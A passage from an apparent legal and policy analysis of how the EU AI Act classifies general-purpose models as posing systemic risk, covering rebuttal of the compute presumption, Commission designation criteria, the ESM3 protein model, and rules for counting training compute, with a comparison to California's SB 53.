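Training starts on 1 April and runs at a steady pace for 90 days. The model passes 10^25 operations five-sixths of the way through, on about 15 June. The Commission hasn't replied, but according to the Commission, the stricter duties begin when the model passes that threshold. How they apply to a model still in training is less certain. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the Commission had promised to clarify the duties during development but gave no significant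 explanation in the final text.

By July the company has a finished model, which solves 47% of the coding problems. The Commission would now find it hard to argue that the model matches the most advanced ones. The model exceeds the threshold by only 20%, which is about seven weeks' growth if frontier training compute grows fourfold a year. The gap in test scores is also far larger than the error in the original forecast.

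Suppose the Commission accepts the argument on 1 September. The company's duties end that day, after about eleven weeks. In December, the company gives the model further training in step-by-step reasoning. This uses little additional compute, but the coding score rises to 80%. The company must notify again, because the Commission's decision was based on test results that no longer describe the model. The Commission may now classify the model as a systemic-risk model.

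Small changes to the example make the outcome much harder to predict. If the original forecast had been 75%, plus or minus 15 points, its range would have included scores above the leaders'. The company would probably have failed at that stage, because it had the burden of proof. Or suppose the finished model is far behind the leaders in coding but equals them in chemistry. The definition refers to the "capabilities" of the most advanced models without saying whether a model must match them in every area. The company would point to its model's average score. The Commission could reply that one advanced capability is enough if it is dangerous.

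### Capability without systemic risk

A provider might instead concede that its model is as capable as the most advanced models but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. Scholars disagree about whether high-impact capabilities alone are enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. If they are, a provider can't rebut the presumption this way.

Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. They read Article 51(1) together with the definition of systemic risk, which also requires a significant impact and the potential to spread at scale. They concede that Article 51(1) initially seems to support the opposite view, because a model qualifies if it meets any one of the listed conditions. But without the definition's further requirements, they argue, the law would classify every frontier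 model, including one whose near-perfect safeguards left it with no systemic risk.

Heim and Koessler take the opposite view. In their account of the Act, a model presumed to have high-impact capabilities is "thus" presumed to pose systemic risk. Hobbhahn's study likewise treats classification as following from the capabilities. The Act's preamble supports this reading. Under *Recital 111*, a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". Recitals are not themselves binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles they introduce.

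Article 52(2) is probably the best textual evidence for Hacker and colleagues. It describes a model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is to have high-impact capabilities, and then allows the provider to show that the model presents no systemic risk. The provider could never show this if high-impact capabilities always meant systemic risk. The paragraph isn't limited to models that merely cross the compute threshold, though one could reply that the drafters had those models in mind.

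The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the provider bears the burden of proof. If the provider says nothing, high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model, since Article 52(3) does not require the European Commission to prove systemic risk too. But the provider can still avoid classification by proving that the model does not present systemic risk. The Commission takes roughly this position in its guidelines, saying that models with high-impact capabilities typically present systemic risks but that there may be exceptions.

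It is harder to say what such an exception would look like. The guidelines rule out the most obvious candidate, a model with strong safeguards. A provider can count measures it has taken or plans to take against misuse towards its duty to reduce risk, but it cannot use them to avoid classification. This directly contradicts the example of near-perfect safeguards, but with good reason, because a provider whose safeguards exempted its model would no longer have a legal duty to keep them working.

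A provider could also argue that its model has small reach, but the definition of systemic risk gives this little weight because a model can qualify through either its reach or its foreseeable harms. A model with a few hundred users could still help one of them attack a hospital network. A provider that limits reach by restricting access also comes close to relying on a safeguard. The Joint Research Centre also published a study on measuring reach, which proposes using it to bring more models into the class. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that the proposal would exempt providers with only a few thousand users from reporting.

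A more promising argument relies on the requirement that systemic risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider several readings and conclude that, as the law stands, the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. A provider could concede that its model matches the most advanced models but argue that it is not significantly more dangerous than older ones. For example, it might show that the model is exceptional at translation and legal drafting but gives an attacker no more help than models that have been available for years.

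Such a provider would have to address many dangers, including the four systemic risks that the Code of Practice names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. If tests show that the model is far behind the leading models in all four areas, the provider can instead argue that it does not match their capabilities, which is the first ground and is easier to prove with benchmarks. If the model equals the leading models in even one area, the claim that it presents no systemic risk becomes difficult to believe.

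The second ground therefore has a basis in Article 52 but very little content. If the Commission insisted on judging capability by an average score, the ground might help a provider whose model matches the frontier overall but lacks the particular abilities that make frontier models dangerous. Even then, the provider would be trying to disprove a loosely defined risk. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk in the Act is a flexible and uncertain legal category that stands in for what regulators don't know about these models. That uncertainty favours the Commission, because the provider bears the burden of proof.

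### Rebuttals in practice

No attempt at rebuttal, successful or not, had become public by early December 2026. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to have a list of systemic-risk models published and to keep it up to date, but no list appears to have been published. It is therefore impossible to tell whether any provider has tried to rebut the presumption, or how demanding the word "manifestly" is in practice.

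Providers and the European Commission may have dealt with the question privately. The Commission says that its AI Office, which supervises these models, has received information from providers and held technical discussions with them since August 2025. Formal enforcement is recent. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security, and another copyright and summaries of training data. The Commission did not name the recipients.

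Providers also have a commercial reason to avoid the procedure. To succeed on the first ground, a company has to tell the Commission that its new model is clearly behind competing models, which may contradict its own marketing. The filing is confidential, but once the Commission publishes its list, customers can see which large models are missing from it. A company that already carries out most of the required tests may decide that an exemption isn't worth the effort.

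## Designation by the European Commission below the threshold

The Commission can place a model in the strictest class by designating it, based on its capabilities or impact, even if the model is below 10^25 FLOP. Below that threshold, the presumption does not apply and providers generally need not notify the Commission.

### Two powers to designate

The European Commission's guidelines describe two powers to designate models. Under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) of the Act, the Commission may designate a model if it concludes, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. This power extends to models below the threshold. Under Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. This power mainly concerns models above the threshold, because their providers have to notify the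 Commission.

The duties also start at different times. After a finding of equivalence, they begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. For an unnotified model, they date back to when the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities.

Suppose the Commission issues two decisions on 1 October. The first finds that a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to the most advanced models, so the stricter duties apply to its provider from that day. The second concerns a model that passed 10^25 FLOP on 1 March. Those duties have applied to its provider since 1 March, and the Commission may also fine the provider for failing to notify it.

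Article 52(1) allows the Commission to designate any model presenting systemic risks "of which it has not been notified", whether or not the provider broke a duty to notify. The guidelines limit this power to cases where the provider broke that duty, which protects providers below the threshold from backdated designations. This protection is incomplete because a provider that knows its model matches the most advanced ones already owes the stricter duties and can't safely wait for a decision.

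### The Annex XIII criteria

The annex lists seven criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Some are simple counts, while others leave much to the Commission's judgement.

| Criterion | Measurement or judgement |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Measurement |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Measurement for size, judgement for quality |
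| (c) Training compute, or related quantities such as cost, time or energy | Measurement or estimate |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each | The types are matters of fact; the thresholds need judgement |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Measurement for scores, judgement for most of the rest |
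| (f) High impact on the EU market due to reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU | Measurement for the presumption, judgement otherwise |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Measurement, but with no figure to compare it with |

The Commission must take all seven criteria into account and, according to the European Commission's text of recital 111, make an "overall assessment". The annex gives no weights, so it is unclear whether one strong criterion outweighs several weak ones. This is a problem for the models that designation is most useful for, because they will usually score high on some criteria and low on others. An efficient model may have excellent benchmark scores but few parameters and little training compute. A specialised model may stand out only for its type of output, and a popular one only for its number of users.

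The first three criteria also overlap. Training compute depends on the number of parameters and training tokens, so a small model scores low on two or three criteria for largely the same reason.

The presumption in criterion (f) applies only to that criterion, so a model with 10,000 business users doesn't automatically join the strictest class. The presumption depends on how many businesses the provider has "made available" the model to, whether or not they use it. On a literal reading, a model offered to all customers of a large cloud service could meet the figure on its first day.

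The Commission can specify and update the criteria through a delegated act, a measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its list of priorities, according to an internal document. LexisNexis noted that this did not necessarily rule out adoption during the year.

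### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission may designate a model after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51 for the strictest class. The alert must give the provider's point of contact and set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel may include information it has gathered on its own initiative.

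An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes, however many members take part. After informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives, the Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to do so or to designate the model.

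The two articles do not fully match. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, so strictly read, it does not let the Commission designate a model based on an alert that the model merely matches the most advanced ones. This should matter little in practice, since the Commission could treat the alert as information and designate the model on its own initiative.

### Widely used models

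Criteria (f) and (g) might allow the Commission to designate a model mainly because many people use it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examine this possibility in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a Joint Research Centre study that does not represent the Commission's position. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, excluding those who only see its output, because otherwise almost every internet user would count.

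Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A chatbot with a slight political slant has little effect on any one user, but over millions of conversations it could shift public opinion. The same applies to gender stereotypes, cultural assumptions and false information about subjects such as climate change. The researchers think these harms are almost certainly happening already, but that they are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities and that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

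Under one proposal for measuring reach, companies hosting models would report each model's monthly users. Only people who send more than a set number of requests in the month would count as users, which would exclude one-off visits. The companies would report users of websites and apps separately from customers who connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). Because one API customer may run a service with thousands of users, that service would also report. The authority would then add up the figures for each model.

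Röttger and colleagues reject simpler measures of reach. Downloads and social media mentions show popularity rather than use, and surveys are unreliable because people often don't know which model they are using. They suggest requiring hosts to report once they have thousands of users, and treating reach as relevant to systemic risk once a model has millions of users. The reporting threshold would probably cover hundreds of companies. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

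A harder legal question is whether the European Commission can designate a model that is widely used but has ordinary capabilities. Article 51(1)(b) refers to "capabilities or an impact", and recital 111 treats reach as a separate ground. The Commission also listed the number of users among the criteria for finding an equivalent impact in an earlier set of questions and answers. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues conclude that the annex remains tied to the most advanced models.

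Röttger and colleagues stress that any reasonably capable language model can be biased. This is a good reason to regulate popular models, but also a reason to doubt that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission would therefore invite a court challenge if it designated a model based on reach alone, and would be much safer using reach to support evidence of strong capabilities.

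### ESM3, a specialised protein model

Specialised models raise a different difficulty. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) explores it through ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the developer's API, which filters requests for safety.

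Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present but should. They see designation under Article 51(1)(b) as the easiest short-term remedy. Their argument depends on three premises: that ESM3 could help someone make a biological weapon, that it is a general-purpose AI model, and that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

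For the first premise, they divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. Easing several steps can matter even if none becomes trivial. For example, if each of the seven steps had a 50% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about 0.8% of the time. Raising the chance to 60% for four of the steps would double that to about 1.6%.

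However, software may not affect the steps that stop most attackers. If one of the other three steps had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the same improvement would raise the overall chance from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 31,000. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and untested, and that their model combines obtaining materials, gaining access to a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. The premise is plausible enough to justify testing ESM3, but it does not establish how dangerous ESM3 is.

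The second premise is a legal requirement because the Commission can place only general-purpose models in the strictest class. ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure, label functions and refine designs step by step. Qureshi and colleagues argue that these could count as a wide range of distinct tasks. They also rely on recital 98, under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict missing parts of the data).

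However, all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins. The Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model requires both 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to produce human language, images or video, and ESM3 produces none of these. The guidelines also give models trained specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems" as an example of what isn't general-purpose. High training compute alone isn't enough, because the guidelines exclude a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP if it can do little else.

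The guidelines leave a narrow route for classifying ESM3 as general-purpose, although Qureshi and colleagues find no clear one. Under paragraph 20, a model that fails the indicative test is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The example of physical systems also applies only if the model can do no more than a narrow set of tasks. The Commission could therefore accept ESM3 without rewriting its guidelines, but it would have to explain why many tasks within one field are enough.

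The paper's compute figure makes the downloadable version look stronger on this test than it probably is. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the version with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 771 billion tokens. By the usual formula, one pass through that data would take

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The published figure is about 165 times as high and probably belongs to a larger version. If so, the publicly downloadable version most likely fails both parts of the Commission's test, since reaching even 10^23 FLOP would require about 15 passes through the data.

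To support the third premise, Qureshi and colleagues point out that criterion (d) gives biological sequences as an example, and that published research presents ESM3 as a leading model for protein design. Criterion (d) also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", meaning each type of input or output. This gives the Commission a reasonable basis for comparing a protein model with other protein models, even if a sceptic would object that leading one field is different from matching the most advanced general-purpose models, which can write software, analyse documents and answer questions about biology.

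Even a successful designation would have a limited effect. The provider would have to assess and reduce the risks, for example by restricting future downloads, but it could not recall the copies already on other people's computers.

The case for designating ESM3 is most likely to fail on the general-purpose requirement, which is also an obstacle to designating other biological models such as AlphaFold and RFdiffusion. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to revise its guidelines as well as designate ESM3. The Commission could revise them without other institutions, for instance by adding a test for generality within a specialised field. Parliament and the member states could instead amend the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they were general-purpose, which would be more secure but much slower. The EU could also add biological models to its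 export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

### Reassessment

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider an equivalence designation after six months. Under Article 52(5), the request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

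New reasons could include the release of much better models or a sharp fall in users. A better analysis of facts already available probably would not qualify, so a provider that thinks the original decision was wrong would have to go to court. Six months is also a long wait if a designation rests on reach, which Röttger and colleagues would measure monthly.

### Flexibility and its costs

Designation lets the Commission deal with efficient, specialised and widely used models without lowering the compute threshold. A lower threshold would also bring in many ordinary models and still would not identify the widely used ones. Designation also gives developers less reason to stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, since the Commission could still designate the model.

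The main drawback of designation is the work it requires. For each model, the Commission has to obtain evidence, assess seven criteria and write a decision that can survive a legal challenge. It would presumably also have to hear the provider first, as it does before rejecting a rebuttal. In July 2026, the unit that assesses frontier models had only 36 staff, according to 72news.ru's *Евросоюз ужесточил контроль за безопасностью искусственного интеллекта*, a Russian summary of reporting by Politico. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was also reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to its questions about safety and security.

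Article 52(4) sets no deadline for designation, and each designation covers only one model. If the provider pre-trains a new model from scratch, the Commission has to start again. A six-month process could end after other developers had released models with similar abilities. The Commission would do better to save designation for a few models that clearly stand out than to use it as a general substitute for an outdated threshold.

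Designation is also hard to predict, because the assessment criteria have no set weights from which a developer could calculate the result. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier scholarship warning that vague criteria could lead to uneven or politically influenced designations. An equivalence designation imposes no duties for the period before the decision, which makes the unpredictability less unfair, but that doesn't help a developer that would have designed or released its model differently had it known the outcome.

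### Designations and the public list so far

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under the AI Act by early December 2026. On 25 October, its page for Article 52 linked to the guidelines but not to a designation decision. The Commission's page on the scientific panel, updated on 5 November, mentions a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but no qualified alert. The panel had little time to issue one, since Article 90 began to apply only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*.

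Two other announcements did not involve this power, although they are easy to mistake for uses of it. On 31 July, the Commission published a list of more than 180 organisations. These were signatories to a code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. On 31 August, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, and the decision concerned a service rather than a model, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

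The list required by Article 52(6) of the AI Act should include every systemic-risk model, whether the Commission designated it or the compute presumption applied, so the lack of designations does not explain why the list is still missing. The Act sets no date for publishing it. The Commission must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, which may justify withholding details such as a model's exact training compute, but hardly justifies withholding the names of models already on sale.

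## What counts as one model's training compute

The EU's presumption depends on the computation used to train "a model", but developers rarely stop at one round of training. They continue training the model after release, merge it with other models and use it to train smaller ones. If a developer could count each stage as a separate model, it could keep very capable models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The AI Act gives little guidance on what counts as a single model, so the European Commission set out its own interpretation in its 2025 guidelines.

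### One model for each large pre-training run

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, even if smaller experimental runs come first. The lifecycle includes all later development of the model by the provider or on the provider's behalf, even after release.

A provider can therefore release a much better version under a new name without creating a new model in law. In its FAQ, the European Commission explains that it is hard to say which changes are large enough to create a new model, and that it chose this approach to give providers legal certainty. It concedes that telling whether a release is a new model may require technical details that the provider hasn't published. According to Orrick, the draft guidelines allowed a provider's own modification to create a new model, but the final text does not.

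Under this approach, a provider can't lower a model's compute count simply by pausing training. If it trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, stops for six months and then trains it with another 6 × 10^24, the model's training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The same approach can also help providers. They have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The Commission accepts that this grace period may cover a version released today if it comes from an old pre-training run.

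### What the Commission counts

Heim and Koessler asked whether a threshold should count only pre-training or also later refinement. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes both, along with the generation of synthetic data, which is training data produced by a computer program, often another AI model. In the annex to its guidelines, the Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. It also lists exceptions, which may change as the technology does.

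| Computation | Does the provider have to count it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including samples the provider discards |
| Training other models whose weights (parameters) the provider merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
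| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |
| Research and failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Discarded synthetic samples count because the provider needed them to find the good ones. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. However, the exemption doesn't depend on who published the data, so a provider could lower its total by publishing its own synthetic data. Doing so would help competitors, which should discourage it unless the model is close to the threshold.

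The exception for experiments favours large developers, whose experiments can use more computation than the final training run. Counting that computation would be difficult, though, because the same research may improve a dozen later models and there is no obvious way to divide the computation among them.

The annex's rule on merged weights doesn't address how to count a training run that the merged models share. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, makes ten slightly different versions and averages their weights. Counting the original run once gives a total just over 8 × 10^24, while counting it once per version gives more than 8 × 10^25. The first total is surely right, since the provider performed those operations only once.

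This broad count applies only to systemic-risk models and to deciding whether a model is one. For other purposes, such as the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the parameters, so the same model can have two correct figures for its training compute.

### Estimation and the 30% margin

Providers may use any method of estimation, and the annex describes two. The architecture-based method counts the calculations that the model's design requires. For large language models that use all their parameters for every token, this is usually the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

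C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is their maximum speed in operations per second and U is the share of that speed they achieve on average. For example, an Nvidia H100 has a maximum speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. If 10,000 of them run for 24.6 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 8.4 × 10^24 operations. At 50%, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, so a modest error in U can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

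Every operation counts equally, regardless of numerical precision, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to less precise arithmetic, even though chips can usually do such arithmetic faster.

An estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above the 10^25 threshold. The true figure may be above the threshold whenever an acceptable estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, and below it whenever the estimate is between 10^25 and about 1.4 × 10^25.

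The margin sets how accurate an estimate must be and doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. Article 51 refers to the computation used, not the provider's estimate of it, so a provider that honestly estimated 8 × 10^24 must still notify the Commission if the total passes 10^25. Its early estimate may help to show that it acted in good faith, but the guidelines don't make it a defence.

### A model at exactly 10^25 FLOP

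Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The main run takes

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.4 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Some of the training text came from another of the company's models, which has 400 billion parameters. That model wrote 2 trillion tokens, of which the company kept half and published none. Generating text involves only prediction, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. All 2 trillion tokens count, which adds

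2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is now exactly 10^25 FLOP. The presumption does not yet apply, because the total must be "greater than" 10^25. The company then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to improve its reasoning. This takes another 5 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

For the same model, the result depends heavily on how the company treats the synthetic data. If it wrongly left out the discarded half, its total would be 9.7 × 10^24. If it had published all the data, it could leave out the whole 1.6 × 10^24 and report 8.9 × 10^24.

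All these totals are within 30% of one another, so ordinary estimation error could also change which side of the law's precise threshold the model falls on.

### Modifying another company's model

A company that modifies another provider's model, without acting on that provider's behalf, becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

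The Commission set this threshold as a share because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. Under the usual formula, the parameter count cancels out when a company trains all of a model's parameters on new data, so the share depends only on the number of tokens. If the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the company would need to use more than 5 trillion to exceed a third.

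Few modifications come close to using a third of the original model's training compute. *Thomson* (2026) describes models for legal and other professional work built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The larger one started from a 397-billion-parameter model and received further pre-training on 200 billion tokens. That stage alone would exceed a third only if the original model had trained on fewer than 600 billion tokens, which is very little for a model of that size.

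Under the draft guidelines, a modification could create a new model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. The final threshold is about a hundred times higher for an original model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute must instead use a limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The second limit can be very strict. If the original used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on its modification, while one that can't find out or estimate the figure is limited to about 3.3 × 10^22, roughly 80 times less.

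If a company becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model, the new model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too. The company must notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties, but its documentation and training data summary need only cover the modification.

The main objection to the one-third rule is that a small amount of training can change a model considerably. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that some institutions quickly changed the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the original compute. The post-training methods behind reasoning models strengthen this objection.

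The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still find a significant change below a third. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third, and many will treat that as a fixed threshold. This makes the rule easy to follow for developers who adapt existing models, but it misses some important changes that take little compute.

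### Training divided between companies

The one-third rule also leaves a gap near 10^25 FLOP. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases its weights. Company B, acting independently, trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but B used less than a third of the original amount, so under the indicative rule B is not the provider of a new model. A's own model remains at 9 × 10^24. Neither company has to notify the Commission, although A would have had to if it had done all the training itself.

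If B had used 4 × 10^24 instead, it would have exceeded the one-third threshold and become a provider. Because its model started from A's weights, B would also have to count A's training compute, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

The total could grow further if more companies modify the model in turn. If each may add at most a third of the compute already used for the model it receives, three modifications can bring the total to (4/3)^3, or about 2.4, times the original compute. The guidelines refer to the "original model", which could mean the model at the start of the chain or the version the latest company received. Later companies could add less compute under the first reading, but neither reading clearly requires counting all the modifications together.

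Companies can't safely arrange such a chain, because work done on the first provider's behalf counts as that provider's own. The Commission could also find that a modification made a significant difference, or designate the resulting model. Still, the guidelines have no general ban on dividing up training like the Digital Markets Act's ban on splitting services. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the EU has no independent technical way to check whether developers have disclosed all the relevant training runs.

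A company could also train two models separately and sell them as one service, with software that sends each question to the better model. If each model used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, their combined compute would exceed the threshold. But the annex adds compute together when a developer combines weights. Because these weights remain separate, the service would most likely count as two models, each below the threshold.

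### Distillation

Distillation is the hardest case because a small model can gain abilities from a larger one without using any of its weights. Take a parent model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It writes 5 trillion tokens of unpublished text to train a smaller model with 20 billion parameters. The smaller model's total is

- training: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP
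- generating the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

or 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP altogether, less than half the threshold. The parent's own training need not be counted. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for strict limits on advanced AI, would count it, which would give the smaller model a total of about 4.1 × 10^25 and put it well above the European threshold.

DLA Piper's summary of the guidelines wrongly tells providers to include the original model's compute for distilled versions as well as quantised ones. For distillation, the annex expressly excludes the compute used to train the original model, and the European Commission repeats this in its answers about synthetic data. Providers do need to include that compute for a quantised version, because it still uses the original model's parameters, though it stores them less precisely.

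The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's broad concept of a model. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from another, and they treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle. On that reading, the small model belongs to the lifecycle of a systemic-risk model even though its own compute is only 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the parent's provider can't escape its duties by releasing only the distilled version. If a competitor made an identical model from the parent's answers, the presumption wouldn't apply.

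These two rules can be reconciled if the lifecycle rule determines which model a version belongs to, and the exclusion determines what to count when the distilled model is separate, as a competitor's would be. It makes some sense to treat the parent model's provider and a competitor differently. The provider already has to assess the parent model's risks and knows how it was trained, while a competitor may not know how much compute was used to train it.

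However, a provider could argue that its own distilled model is also separate. Training the small model from scratch on trillions of tokens looks like a new large pre-training run, which in the Commission's view begins a new lifecycle. The Commission's FAQ covers versions "descended from the same large pre-training run", but a distilled model might descend from its parent only by having learned from the parent's answers. The explicit mention of distillation favours the Commission, but the text is too unclear for either side to be confident.

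Some methods combine distillation with direct reuse of weights. For example, a developer may remove parts of a large model and train what remains to imitate the original. The rule on reused weights would count the original model's training compute, while the exception for distillation would exclude it. Counting it is probably the better answer, because the smaller model contains some of the weights that training produced.

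### How California counts

The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is much shorter. It counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. So a developer can't avoid the 10^26 threshold by moving some training to a later stage.

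The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or a margin of error, although New York's law once had a clause on distillation. Suppose every amount in the earlier example were ten times larger. The main run would take 8.4 × 10^25 operations, generating synthetic data 1.6 × 10^25 and reinforcement learning 5 × 10^24. The model would be a frontier model only if the synthetic data counted, because the total is 1.05 × 10^26 with it and 8.9 × 10^25 without it. The developer could argue that generating data beforehand isn't part of a training run. The state could reply that the law lists what the total must "include", which doesn't exclude other computation.

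Under SB 53, if a start-up fine-tunes someone else's model that already exceeds 10^26 operations, the modified version is still a frontier model, because the original run counts. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". The natural reading is that the start-up counts only its own computation and so is not a frontier developer.

That reading protects small companies, but it also lets companies stay below the threshold by dividing the training between them. If two independent companies each contributed 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model, it would be a frontier model at 1.2 × 10^26, yet neither company would have used enough computation to be a frontier developer. The law adds affiliates' revenues together when it identifies large frontier developers, but it has no matching provision for their computation. A court might still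 reject an arrangement that two affiliates had plainly made to avoid the law.

Once a developer is covered, California's law distinguishes between versions of a model more than the EU's single-lifecycle approach does. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute sets no percentage for a substantial modification, but a large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

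## Misreported compute and how a regulator can check it

All these counting rules depend on a figure that the developer calculates from its own records and that the regulator often doesn't see. In the EU, a provider must send its estimate to the European Commission if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 doesn't have to report the figure unless asked. California and New York don't require developers to report a compute figure.

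### Errors, convenient methods and false figures

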